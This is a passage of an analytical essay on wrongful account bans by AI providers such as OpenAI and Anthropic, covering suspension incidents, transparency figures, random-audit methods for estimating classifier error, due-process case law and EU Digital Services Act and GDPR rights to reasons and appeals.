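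On 5 June 2026, OpenAI suspended an undisclosed number of accounts by mistake. *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), Pingoru's copy of the company's status updates, begins at 13:26 UTC with reports of login trouble. Nearly two hours later, OpenAI wrote that "an issue caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended". It announced at 19:09 that it had restored access, but found more affected users two hours after that. It closed the incident the next morning, almost 17 hours after the first update.

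OpenAI described the cause only as "an issue." It might have been a classifier, a faulty database query or an engineer's typing error, so the incident can't be counted as evidence about misuse classifiers. It does show that mistaken suspensions can come in large batches. An average false-positive rate measured in a normal week would not predict a day like this.

*Banned for no reason, terrible support* (Madbaron, 2026) raises doubts about early appeals. Madbaron claims that users who waited got their accounts back, while those who had appealed at once and lost stayed banned. OpenAI's representative on the forum replied that Madbaron's ban came a day before the mass suspension and that a specialist team had reviewed it manually. An outsider cannot tell who is right. The representative also confirmed that support staff could not reopen a final decision, so if the review was mistaken, the ban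 would still be counted as correct in the statistics.

Later that month, OpenAI acknowledged that its abuse and fraud prevention systems had wrongly limited how much some accounts could use Codex. Around the same time, users in the forum thread *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives* reported a wave of bans. At least two said that OpenAI had already vetted them for cybersecurity work. One later got the account back with an apology for an incorrect deactivation. Some users suspected that the bans and the usage limits had the same cause, but OpenAI did not confirm this in the thread. Users reported further closures on 7 November, though EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) describes these reports as unverified.

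### Figures from OpenAI, Google and other platforms

OpenAI does not publish totals comparable to Anthropic's. Its *Trust & transparency* page shows 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026, along with counts of government requests for data, but no headline figures for bans, appeals or reversals. The spreadsheets that OpenAI files under the EU's Digital Services Act contain more detailed numbers. However, OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company files warnings under "suspension" and counts each action separately when it takes several over one piece of content, so the total is not the number of suspended users.

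Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) covers the platforms and search engines that the EU has designated as very large, so its figures do not measure how many people were banned from Google's AI models. According to Maynard's analysis of the platforms' filings, Google Search received 17.8 million complaints in the second half of 2025, and Google did not disclose how many succeeded.

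Maynard found that 39.1% of decided complaints led to a reversal at the very large platforms that disclosed outcomes. Platforms in the EU reversed almost 50 million decisions over two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (2026) puts this at about 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested.

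Anthropic's reversal rate of 10.6% is much lower, but this does not mean its bans are three times as accurate. Many of the EU decisions concern a single post, which a reviewer can look at again. Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing to "a self-graded error rate" that the law provides. It helps show whether appeals ever change decisions, but a platform could raise it by deciding carelessly and then correcting its mistakes, or lower it by rejecting every appeal.

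Maynard explains that EU rules also require very large platforms to report the accuracy, precision and recall (the detection rate) of their automated moderation for each service and language. An AI provider could report the same figures for each category of misuse.

### Measuring the error rate with random audits

To find out how often bans are wrong, a provider has to check a random sample of bans that nobody contested. Appeals don't provide a random sample, because users decide whether to file them. User feedback has the same weakness. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) advises wrongly flagged Codex users to report the error through a feedback command, which helps OpenAI tune the classifier but doesn't reveal how many other wrongly flagged users didn't report it.

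A provider can estimate how often its bans are wrong from a modest sample. If reviewers read the records behind 1,000 randomly chosen bans and find 50 mistakes, the error rate is about 5%, give or take 1.4 percentage points, whether the provider banned one million accounts or eleven million. If they find no mistakes, the provider can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.3%. Anthropic had about 11 million uncontested bans in the first half of 2026. A 2% error rate among them would mean 220,000 wrongly banned accounts, five times the number it reversed.

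The provider should draw separate samples for misuse, location and fraud, since a combined rate would have the same defect as the combined overturn rate. It should also mix in some accounts that it did not ban, without telling reviewers which are which, so that they don't assume guilt. Two people should judge each case independently. Kath and colleagues cite research in which human annotators agreed only moderately about implicitly toxic statements, and a penetration tester's intentions are unlikely to be easier to judge. Sometimes the record won't show whether the hospital gave permission, so reviewers can't tell whether the ban was correct. The provider should publish the number of such cases instead of counting them as correct bans.

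An audit like this measures precision, but it can't show how much abuse the classifier misses. In the first example, the classifier misses five abusive accounts among the almost 999,000 it didn't flag. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those unflagged accounts would almost certainly find none of the five.

A provider could start measuring how often its flags are wrong on ordinary accounts now, because it has the records and its staff can get permission to read them. When customers store the records themselves, the provider can't read them, but it could pick flags at random by reference number and ask each customer to have a trained employee judge the conversations against a standard form. The customer would return only "broke the rule", "did not" or "cannot tell". The provider must pick the flags itself, since customers could choose ones that suit them, and it must do so before the records expire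 after 30 days.

Some customers will refuse to answer and some will lie, but the provider can at least count the refusals. Suppose it selects 100 flags, receives answers on 70, and learns that 14 of those were false. The share of false flags among the 100 is then between 14%, if every unanswered flag was correct, and 44%, if every one was false. A range that wide is of limited use, but reporting it is more honest than ignoring the missing answers and reporting 20%.

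The contract could deal with lying by letting an outside auditor visit the customer, read a random subset of the same conversations under a duty of confidentiality, and report only the counts. Customers would have to accept this when they signed up, because a guilty firm that has just lost its account has little reason to admit an auditor. The hospital might also have to agree, so the auditor would still be unable to read some records.

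A provider could estimate how often flags are wrong more cheaply by running a different model over every flagged conversation in a secure enclave and releasing only how often it disagreed with the classifier. Disagreement doesn't always mean the classifier was wrong, and both models may make the same mistake. The provider would therefore first have to compare the second model's results with those of human reviewers, using conversations whose owners had agreed to let people read them. It would then have to keep repeating the comparison on new cases, including some from security firms, whose work the models are most likely to misclassify.

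## What a fair hearing requires

A provider that audits its bans may learn that 5% of them are wrong, but this does not help the hospital's security firm unless somebody reviews the firm's own case. Courts have long decided what such a review must include when a government takes away someone's job, licence or income. Their constitutional rules bind governments, not companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, but much of the reasoning applies to anyone who judges a stranger.

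### Notice, an answer, an impartial decision-maker and reasons

Procedural fairness concerns how someone reaches a decision, whatever the decision is. Its four core duties are to tell the person the case against them, consider their answer, leave the decision to someone impartial, and give reasons for it.

The notice has to contain enough detail for the account holder to answer the accusation. If it says only "Cyber abuse, high severity", a firm with ten testers can't tell which tester's work is in question, or from which day. The answer then has to reach somebody who can still change the outcome.

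The U.S. Supreme Court set a fairly relaxed standard of impartiality in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about welfare payments. An official with some earlier involvement in a case could still decide it, but not one who had taken part in the decision under review. A provider can meet that standard by sending each appeal to an employee who took no part in the suspension. A harder problem is an employee who is new to the case but assumes that the software is right. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron describes a tendency among hearing officers to presume that computer systems are infallible.

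When a decision-maker gives reasons, someone else can check the decision. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 6 Notes on key cases* describes an English case in which a board awarded a prison officer less than half the compensation that an employment tribunal would have given, without explaining why. The officer had no right of appeal. The Court of Appeal required the board to give reasons, because otherwise nobody could judge whether it had acted lawfully.

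### Accuracy and respect for the person

These duties make a correct decision more likely and treat the accused as someone whose account of events matters. In *Joint Anti-Fascist Refugee Committee v. McGrath* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court considered organisations that the Attorney General had listed as Communist without a hearing. Justice Felix Frankfurter, in a separate opinion agreeing with the result, wrote that nobody had found a better way to reach the truth, or to create the feeling that justice had been done, than to give a person notice of the case against them and a chance to answer it.

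The psychologist Tom Tyler studied that feeling, notably by interviewing Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and courts. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) summarises the research on procedural justice, including Tyler's. People are more willing to accept decisions, even ones that go against them, when the authority gives them a voice and explains itself in a way that signals neutrality and respect. They also obey authorities they regard as proper, even when they don't benefit. It is unclear how well this applies to a business that is losing money every day, which may care much more about getting its account back than about being treated politely.

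An appeals process can be accurate without being respectful, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose one provider has a very reliable second model reread the firm's conversations inside a secure enclave, then sends the firm only the word "upheld" or "reversed". Another provider has an experienced employee telephone the firm, listen for an hour and explain the rules, but the employee has seen only the four-word signal and has to uphold the ban. Tyler's findings suggest that many users would prefer the telephone call, although an innocent firm would be more likely to win its appeal with the first provider. A provider that judged its appeals by a satisfaction survey could therefore end up with courteous reviewers who don't correct wrongful bans.

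Abiri makes the opposite point about accuracy, that even a well-behaved AI system can provoke a crisis if people don't accept the authority of those who run it. Where a provider cannot explain each decision, Abiri suggests published principles for the whole system, short letters giving reasons when the consequences are serious, and a second review within a published time limit. But Abiri doubts that good procedure is enough for a private company, because it can make the company's use of its power less arbitrary without explaining why the company should have that power. This objection seems weaker for a security firm that chose its supplier and can choose another, and stronger if only two or three companies sell models good enough for the firm's work.

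Frankfurter accepted that a hearing might matter less for technical questions that can be settled by proof. Questions such as whether an account logged in from an unsupported country, or whether a classifier's score exceeded its threshold, come close to that. But the security firm wants to show that its tester had permission, and nobody can determine that from the score.

### Undisclosed evidence and the duty to give the gist

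Notice can make a big difference to an appeal, as it did for William Greene, an aeronautical engineer who ran a company making equipment for the American armed forces. In 1951 a security board revoked his clearance. Before hearing his appeal, a separate review board sent him a letter listing the suspicions against him, including that he had visited the Russian embassy and mixed with Communists. At the hearing in January 1952, Greene explained that he had gone to embassies to sell his company's products and that the suspect acquaintances were friends of his former wife. Colleagues and military officers supported him, and the review board restored his clearance six days later.

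The Secretary of the Navy overrode that result in 1953 without a hearing, and Greene lost his job. At a later hearing, officials read out hostile remarks from unnamed people whom he could not question. The board members normally had not met such informants either. They worked from an investigator's summary, without questioning the investigator. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court stated the principle that when government action seriously injures someone and depends on findings of fact, the government must disclose its evidence so that the person can show that it is untrue. However, the Court ruled for Greene on the narrower ground that neither Congress nor the President had authorised the procedure used against him, and it did not decide whether the Constitution forbids such a procedure.

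The Court worried about informants with bad memories or grudges. Grudges aren't a concern with a classifier, but a provider that acts on a flag without reading the conversation is in much the same position as the board with its summary. The embassy visits, like the tester's questions about remote access, look sinister until someone explains the job.

In the successful 1952 hearing, Greene never saw the confidential reports, but he knew roughly what was in them. English law calls this the gist of the case. In *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department, ex parte Doody* (1993), the House of Lords confirmed that prisoners serving mandatory life sentences had a right to make written representations about the minimum term the Home Secretary set for them, as the Law Gazette reported. Lord Mustill reasoned that people usually cannot say anything worthwhile without knowing what may count against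 them, so fairness will very often require the decision-maker to tell them the gist.

One sentence would be enough for the security firm, such as "On Monday your account asked about a weakness in this software, and on Thursday about keeping remote access." The firm could then find the tester, the contract and the permission within an hour. Under OpenAI's design, the provider doesn't have the information to write that sentence, so the firm would have to look for it in its own full alert. *Doody* offers little guidance on a decision-maker that doesn't know the gist itself.

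Fairness may also require some information about the method behind a finding. Administrative Law Matters' *Administrative Law Values IV* discusses *Bushell v. Secretary of State for the Environment*, an English dispute over a motorway in which the government relied on a traffic report built on assumptions and statistical models. Lord Diplock accepted that objectors should have enough information to challenge the report's accuracy, but the House of Lords allowed the inquiry to refuse cross-examination of officials about their forecasting method. By analogy, the firm might reasonably ask how often the classifier wrongly flags penetration testers, without being entitled to inspect the classifier.

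### From *Goldberg* to *Mathews*

In *Goldberg*, New York gave welfare recipients seven days' notice, written reasons and a chance to reply in writing before it stopped their payments, and a full hearing afterwards. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough, because a person who wrongly loses welfare may have nothing to live on while waiting for the hearing. Before stopping payments, the state had to let recipients appear in person, give evidence orally and question hostile witnesses.

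The Court's objection to written replies applies equally to an appeal form on a website. Someone who writes in advance cannot adapt the argument to the points that trouble the decision-maker. The security firm may send five pages about its professional certificates when the reviewer only wants to know whether the hospital agreed.

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court declined to extend the same right to disability benefits. It listed three factors to consider:

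1. the private interest that the decision affects;
2. the risk of a mistaken decision under the existing procedure, and the probable value of any additional safeguard;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of that safeguard.

The Court thought disabled workers were generally less desperate than welfare recipients, since eligibility for disability benefits did not depend on poverty. It also thought written medical reports were a fairly reliable basis for a decision. It therefore allowed the government to stop George Eldridge's payments before a hearing, even though it took more than a year to hold a hearing and reach a final decision. Justice William Brennan dissented, noting that Eldridge's family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that parents and children were sleeping in one bed.

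Providers could cite *Mathews* to support a brief procedure, but Eldridge received far more than a suspended AI user typically gets. Before the payments stopped, the agency wrote to him with its reasons and offered him time to send more evidence. Its procedures also gave recipients a summary of the evidence and access to the file.

The parties in *Mathews* also argued over reversal rates. Their figures ranged from 58.6%, for one group of appealed decisions, to 3.3% overall. The Court called such figures relevant but not controlling, partly because claimants could add new evidence on appeal. Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 could support a similar argument, because it reversed 10.6% of the bans that users appealed but only about 0.4% of all bans.

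*Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) rejects this kind of weighing, arguing that nobody should induce vulnerable people to give up basic rights because a utilitarian calculation projects that they would be better off. This objection is serious when someone's subsistence is at stake, but it has less force for a commercial subscription. A provider that receives hundreds of thousands of appeals also has to ration its reviewers' time.

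### The three factors applied to two accounts

The Supreme Court did not turn its test into arithmetic, but a rough formula helps to show what a provider would need to know. Let *q* be the share of suspensions that are wrong, *s* the share of those mistakes that an extra safeguard would correct, *L* the loss that each correction saves the user, and *C* the cost of the safeguard per case. The safeguard is worth having when

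$$q \times s \times L > C$$

Suppose the safeguard is a skilled review within one day, instead of the eleven days OpenAI took to restore log4j's account. It costs $200 and corrects half of the mistakes. A hobbyist who uses the model to write stories loses $5 of enjoyment a day, so regaining access ten days sooner is worth $50. The security firm loses $5,000 a day in delayed work, so the same ten days are worth $50,000.

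| Input | Hobby account | Security firm | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss avoided, *L* | $50 | $50,000 | The provider rarely knows what a user stands to lose |
| Mistakes corrected, *s* | 50% | 50% | Depends on what the reviewer can see |
| Cost, *C* | $200 | $200 | Leaves out any harm by attackers who regain access |
| Wrong suspensions, *q*, needed to justify the review | Impossible | Above 0.8% | Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published *q* |

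For the hobbyist, the review is worth at most $25 even if every suspension is wrong. Reviewing all 398,000 appeals that Anthropic received in the first half of 2026 would cost about $80 million, and other customers might have to pay for it. A cheaper safeguard could still pass the test. If a more specific notice cost 10 cents and helped 5% of wrongly suspended hobbyists clear themselves ten days sooner, it would be worthwhile as long as more than 4% of suspensions were wrong.

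The firm's case also depends on the other inputs. If the reviewer sees only "cyber abuse, high severity", *s* is close to zero and the review is worthless, however much the firm is losing. The firm needs a safeguard that brings in new evidence, such as a call to the hospital.

Harm from attackers can also reverse the result. Suppose that for every hundred attackers who appeal, a fast review restores one whom a slower review would have caught, and that each restored attacker does $1 million of damage. This adds an expected $10,000 to the cost of each guilty firm's appeal. The fast review is then worthwhile only if more than about 29% of suspensions are wrong, up from 0.8%. Nobody outside the providers can say whether their suspensions are wrong that often, and the providers may not know either.

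The hobbyist's $50 figure may also be wrong for a particular person. The Court in *Mathews* designed its rule for the "generality of cases", and Eldridge's family suffered because they were not typical. A freelance programmer may earn a living through the same $20 subscription that someone else uses for stories. A provider that sorted appeals by plan price would miss this difference, so providers should let users explain what they are losing and review urgent cases sooner.

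### When the hearing may follow the suspension

A grand jury indicted bank president James Mallen for making false statements to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits. The agency suspended him before hearing his side. In *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed this because the agency had an important reason to act promptly and there was substantial assurance that the suspension was not baseless. That assurance came from the grand jury, an independent body that had found probable cause to believe Mallen had committed a crime. Given that protection, the Court accepted a wait of up to 90 days between his request for a hearing and a decision.

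The Court applied the same reasoning in *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997) to Richard Homar, a university police officer whom the state police arrested in a drug raid and charged with a felony. The university could suspend him without pay and without a prior hearing because an independent third party had found probable cause. But the charges were dropped within a week, and the Court noted that this substantially increased the risk of a mistaken suspension. Homar could not tell his side until 18 September, 17 days after the charges were dropped. Officials then told him only that the police information was "very serious in nature", which, like the label "high severity", gave him nothing specific to answer. They did not mention that the information included an alleged confession, so he could not dispute it.

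A provider that receives the signal "biological weapons, critical severity" clearly has a reason to act at once. If only one such flag in 1,000 is correct, but each correct one lets the provider prevent $1 billion of damage, a suspension prevents $1 million of damage on average, far more than the $50,000 a business like the security firm might lose in ten days. The provider should therefore suspend the account first and hear the user afterwards.

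But the provider has no independent finding of probable cause. It trained the classifier, set the threshold and acted on the result itself. In this example, 999 of every 1,000 suspended users are innocent. The possible damage justifies suspending them without a hearing first, but it doesn't justify a wait as long as Mallen's, because the Court accepted 90 days partly because a mistake was unlikely. A wait that long would also outlast the records that OpenAI's system keeps for 30 days.

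A closer comparison is *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), which the Court discussed in *Mallen*. A state suspended a horse trainer for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. The test was enough to suspend him before a hearing. But he was as likely as not to serve all 15 days before the state had to prove its case, and the Court found that delay unconstitutional. A classifier's flag is weaker evidence than a drug test, which detects a particular substance. A user flagged for catastrophic misuse should therefore have a hearing within days, preferably within hours.

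The provider might also avoid some of the harm by restricting the account instead of closing it. Homar argued that the university could have suspended him with pay, and the Court answered that taxpayers need not pay an officer who can't work. That answer doesn't help a provider much, because a restricted business could keep paying for a weaker model, or for one that refuses all questions about biology, while somebody looked into the flag. Restriction would be a poor solution if the provider had good reason to think the account belonged to a criminal, but it would let most innocent users continue much of their work.

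### Due process for automated decisions

Citron argues that these rules, which courts developed for human officials, fail when software makes the decision. When American states automated decisions about welfare and medical benefits, programmers sometimes changed the benefit rules by mistake while translating them into code. The systems in Colorado and Texas kept no record of the facts and rules behind each decision, so a person who got a hearing had little to challenge.

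Citron also criticises the *Mathews* test because the expense of having an expert explain the software's error to a hearing officer would be hard to justify in any one case. With the hobbyist's numbers, a $50 loss could never justify a $500,000 examination of a classifier. If the same fault wrongly suspended 20,000 users, however, they would lose $1 million, and an examination that prevented three quarters of those suspensions would save $750,000. Citron therefore proposes partly replacing the contest between two sides at a hearing with investigators who check the quality of the whole system.

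One could reply that *Mathews* already requires courts to consider cases in general, so a court could count all 20,000 users, although a single claimant would have trouble proving that number. In practice, a modern classifier is also harder to investigate than the software Citron studied. That software applied written rules, so an investigator could compare the code with the statute and find the mistake. A classifier has no line of code that defines penetration testing, so the investigator would have to run many examples through it and measure the errors. Even a thorough investigation would not establish whether the hospital had given its permission.

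In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban propose a right to challenge significant individual AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to regulation of the systems themselves. They distinguish laws that set precise rules from those that set a general standard, and laws that guarantee only a procedure from those that also give people substantive rights. For the security firm, a precise rule might require a human decision within three days, while a standard might require "meaningful reconsideration". A substantive right might oblige the provider to restore any account whose owner proves that the test was authorised. Without such a right, a reviewer could hear the firm's appeal, accept that the hospital had agreed to the test, and still refuse to reopen the account.

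A right to contest helps only the people who use it. Most of the users Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026 did not appeal, so a better hearing would not have helped them. Those banned wrongly would need the kind of systematic check that Citron recommends. Guilty users can also appeal, and a gang that files 50 appeals may learn from the replies how to avoid being flagged again.

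## Which laws give a banned user reasons and an appeal

William Greene and George Eldridge could invoke the Constitution because the government had acted against them. American courts sometimes treat a private body as a "state actor" that must also respect constitutional rights, for example when it performs a function that traditionally only government has performed. But they have refused to treat companies as state actors merely because they carry other people's speech.

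In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that a nonprofit running public access television channels in New York was not a state actor, even though the city had chosen it to run the channels and state rules required it to accept programmes from anyone. The nonprofit had suspended two producers after a dispute over a film that criticised it. A federal appeals court applied the same reasoning in *Prager University v. Google* (2020), after YouTube restricted access to some of a conservative media organisation's videos. The court held that YouTube's size and its open invitation to post videos did not make it part of the government.

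Both cases concerned free speech, but a due process claim has to meet the same requirement. To meet it, a suspended AI user would have to prove, for example, that officials had forced the provider to close the account.

### What contract law leaves

Without a constitutional claim, an American user has to rely mainly on the contract. If the terms promise notice or an appeal and the provider gives neither, the user can sue. But the provider writes the terms, and terms for online services commonly cap damages and reserve a broad power to suspend accounts. American courts generally require parties to perform a contract in good faith, but this duty rarely overrides a power the contract expressly grants. The hospital's security firm, losing $5,000 a day, might win and recover only the fees it had paid. A bank can negotiate a better clause before it signs, such as a right to speak to a reviewer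 within a day, but someone with a $20 subscription has to accept the terms as written.

German courts have more power over standard terms. On 29 July 2021, the Federal Court of Justice decided two cases against Facebook, which had deleted users' posts about migrants and temporarily suspended their accounts for breaking its rules on hate speech. The court accepted that Facebook could forbid speech that the law allows, but it struck down the terms on deletion and suspension because they lacked two commitments. Facebook had to commit to telling users about a deletion, at least afterwards. It also had to commit to warning users before a suspension, giving the reason and considering their reply, except in narrowly defined cases. Facebook had to restore the posts.

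In this respect, a German Facebook user has a stronger right than Richard Homar had against a public university. It is uncertain whether an AI user has the same right. The court balanced Facebook's freedom to run its business against its users' freedom of expression on a network where they address other people, and a tester questioning a model has no such audience. But German law also protects businesses against unfair standard terms, so a German security firm could claim this right if German law governed its contract. The provider would presumably reply that suspected cyberattacks fall under the exceptions.

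### Reasons, complaints and outside review under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act put similar duties into law across the Union. It protects companies as well as individuals, according to the text published by the Council of the European Union, but a user's rights depend on which type of service suspended them. A hosting service, such as a cloud storage company, stores information that a user provides, at that user's request. An online platform, such as a social network, is a hosting service that also makes the information available to the public at the user's request.

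Under Article 17, any hosting service that suspends an account because the user's content is illegal or breaks its terms must send the user a statement of reasons by the day the suspension starts. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the rule and why the content breaks it, any use of automated means, and the ways to challenge the decision. Article 17 therefore doesn't forbid hosting services from using software to ban users without human involvement, as long as they disclose it in the statement. The duty to give reasons doesn't apply to deceptive bulk advertising. It also covers only suspensions over content, so someone banned for logging in from an unsupported country probably could not rely on it.

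Article 20 covers only online platforms. They must let users complain electronically and free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Platforms must have qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints and may not rely on automated means alone. If a complaint contains sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse the suspension. Either way, it must give the user a reasoned decision.

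Article 21 also covers only online platforms. It lets the user take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. One such body is the Appeals Centre, which has had a lot of trouble obtaining content from platforms. The user pays nothing or a nominal fee, and if the platform loses, it pays the body's fees. The body has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in highly complex disputes. Its decisions do not bind either side, and the user can go to court at any stage.

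Small companies are exempt from Articles 20 and 21. After a warning, platforms must also temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. That would deal with a gang that filed 50 hopeless appeals under one name, but not one that used a different name for each appeal.

Even if all three articles applied to the security firm, they might not help it much. The statement of reasons must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible", and a provider that knows only a category and a severity could argue that four words and a date meet that standard. The firm would answer that the notice must also contain enough for it to use its right to complain. Article 20 requires qualified staff at the complaint stage but doesn't require them to have read the conversations. An employee who looked at the four words and confirmed them might satisfy the rule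 against purely automated decisions while adding nothing to the software's judgement. The firm could object that the provider had not handled its complaint diligently. If the dispute then went to an outside body that took the full 90 days, the encrypted record would have expired long before the decision.

### Whether ChatGPT's designation brings these rights

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category for search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports that ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 185.6 million monthly EU users in the six months to the end of September. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission considers ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine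 because it can search the web to answer queries.

From January 2027, the designation will also require OpenAI to assess and reduce systemic risks, undergo an annual independent audit and set up a separate compliance function, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. None of these duties gives an individual user an appeal. The closest is a requirement to publish a concise summary of the terms, including the available remedies, but this does little to help a user who has no remedy.

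The extra duties could still help banned users as a group. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that OpenAI must assess risks to fundamental rights. A wrongful ban can interfere with one of these, a person's freedom of expression and information. An auditor could reasonably ask how often ChatGPT's classifiers ban people by mistake, the sort of systematic check that Danielle Citron recommends.

However, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, and most bans for misuse have little to do with search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that searching the web isn't how most people experience ChatGPT, and that it is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. They think OpenAI may have to assess the chat function's risks anyway, as a system related to the search engine.

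The designation doesn't settle whether Article 17 applies. The Act divides intermediary services into those that transmit data, those that store it briefly to speed up transmission, and those that host it, but doesn't assign search engines to any of these groups. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that search engines are hosting services because they store users' queries to personalise results. ChatGPT similarly stores prompts so that users can continue earlier conversations. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) takes the view that ChatGPT's search function is a hosting service because it stores users' feedback.

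Lorente and Gardhouse cite Hacker and colleagues, who disagree, arguing that people request information from a generative model rather than provide it, since the model produces the text. Lorente and Gardhouse reply that the user still provides the prompts. This seems right for someone who keeps a history of conversations and expects it to remain available. It also fits bans for misuse, which usually depend on what the user typed. An EU user banned from ChatGPT therefore has a good argument for a statement of reasons, but the argument depends on the stored conversations and was just as good before the designation.

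Private conversations are harder to bring under Articles 20 and 21 because nobody has made them available to the public. Lorente and Gardhouse accept that prompts don't currently count as publicly available, even when the user shares a conversation through a link. They think that public custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions and publish for others, do count. If OpenAI removes a user's public GPT, the user has a strong case for an internal complaint and outside review.

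If OpenAI instead closes the same person's account over a private chat, the answer may depend on whether the law treats ChatGPT as one service or several. Vermeulen and Lemoine mention that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not for its messaging, which suggests that the law would treat ChatGPT as several services. OpenAI could also argue that publishing GPTs is a "minor and purely ancillary feature" of ChatGPT, which can exclude a service from the definition of an online platform.

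OpenAI has offered appeals more widely than a narrow reading of the Act would require. Its 2024 *DSA Transparency Report* covers accounts terminated over content and states that users can generally appeal to a human agent. Its 2025 report refers to Article 20 complaints against "certain moderation decisions" without specifying which decisions. X's *Digital Services Act* page informs users that they can appeal an account suspension internally, go to a certified dispute body, or do both.

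On its general moderation page, *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti*, OpenAI promises only that it "may notify you with details and reasons". Where Article 17 applies, OpenAI must do so. But the page is for users worldwide, so this wording doesn't prove that OpenAI withholds reasons from Europeans.

Two other duties apply to every intermediary service, so they don't depend on whether ChatGPT counts as a host. The provider must enforce its content rules diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard for users' fundamental rights. It must also offer a contact point that does not rely solely on automated tools. OpenAI gives EU users an AI chat interface as their contact point and also lists a telephone number, while Anthropic uses a chat tool on its support site. A banned user who could not reach a person through the provider's listed channels would have grounds to complain to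 a regulator.

### Claude.ai and customers of the API

In February 2026, Anthropic said that only "some aspects" of Claude.ai, its chat service, fall within the Act. The overview of its report doesn't list them, but web search is probably one, because the overview mentions blocking web addresses through an outside search provider. A banned Claude user cannot tell from this whether Anthropic accepts a duty to give reasons. But if Lorente and Gardhouse are right about stored prompts, a saved conversation with Claude should count as much as one with ChatGPT.

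Anthropic has also calculated that its EU user numbers are "well below" 45 million, the threshold for the extra duties on very large services. Articles 17, 20 and 21 have no such threshold. The exemption for small companies is for firms with fewer than 50 staff, so Anthropic is much too big for it.

Neither company's report mentions its API. OpenAI's lists ChatGPT Search, ChatGPT for individual users, custom GPTs, its developer forum and the video generator Sora 1, while Anthropic's covers only Claude.ai. Leaving a service out of a report doesn't exempt it from the Act, but an API customer has a weaker claim than someone with a ChatGPT account, because a service counts as a hosting service only if it stores information at the user's request.

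The security firm chose zero data retention and kept the records itself. If OpenAI stores nothing at the firm's request, it is hard to describe OpenAI as the firm's host, and Article 17 gives the firm no right to a statement of reasons. A firm that chooses zero data retention to protect its clients' secrets may therefore lose its best legal claim to an explanation. A customer that uses the API's file storage has a better argument. A customer with ordinary 30-day logs is somewhere in between, because OpenAI does store those logs, but for its own monitoring and whether or not the customer wants them.

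Another EU law, a 2019 regulation on fairness for business users of online intermediaries, requires an intermediary to give reasons for a suspension and, unless it is small, to run a complaints procedure. The law covers services that connect businesses with consumers, such as a booking site that lists hotels. The security firm buys access to a model for its own testers, so it would almost certainly have to rely on its contract instead.

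### Automated decisions under European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, applies whether or not the provider is a host. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that relies solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 also lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

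Providers could argue that a ban is not solely automated if an employee approves it. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar argument in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21, 2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a credit score for a person whom a lender then refused a loan, and it argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no protection, because SCHUFA would not have had to give the information needed to explain the score, and the lender would not normally have had it.

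By analogy, a classifier's flag could itself count as the decision if the employee who approves the ban relies heavily on it. An employee who sees only "cyber abuse, high severity" has little else to rely on. The comparison isn't exact, because an AI provider both calculates the flag and acts on it, so a court might instead ask whether the employee made a real contribution to the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal did this in 2023, when drivers challenged Uber's deactivation of their accounts for suspected fraud, and found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic.

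The ban also has to affect the person significantly. Drivers who lose their Uber accounts lose income, and so would a freelance programmer who depends on Claude. A hobbyist who can quickly switch to a competitor has a weaker case. The amount of money at stake doesn't have to be large. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check.

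The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from their data. A complicated formula would not be enough. The court suggested that a company might explain how far different data would have changed the result. In a misuse case, a provider might similarly say, "We would not have suspended you without Thursday's question about security tools." That explanation would help attackers as well as honest testers.

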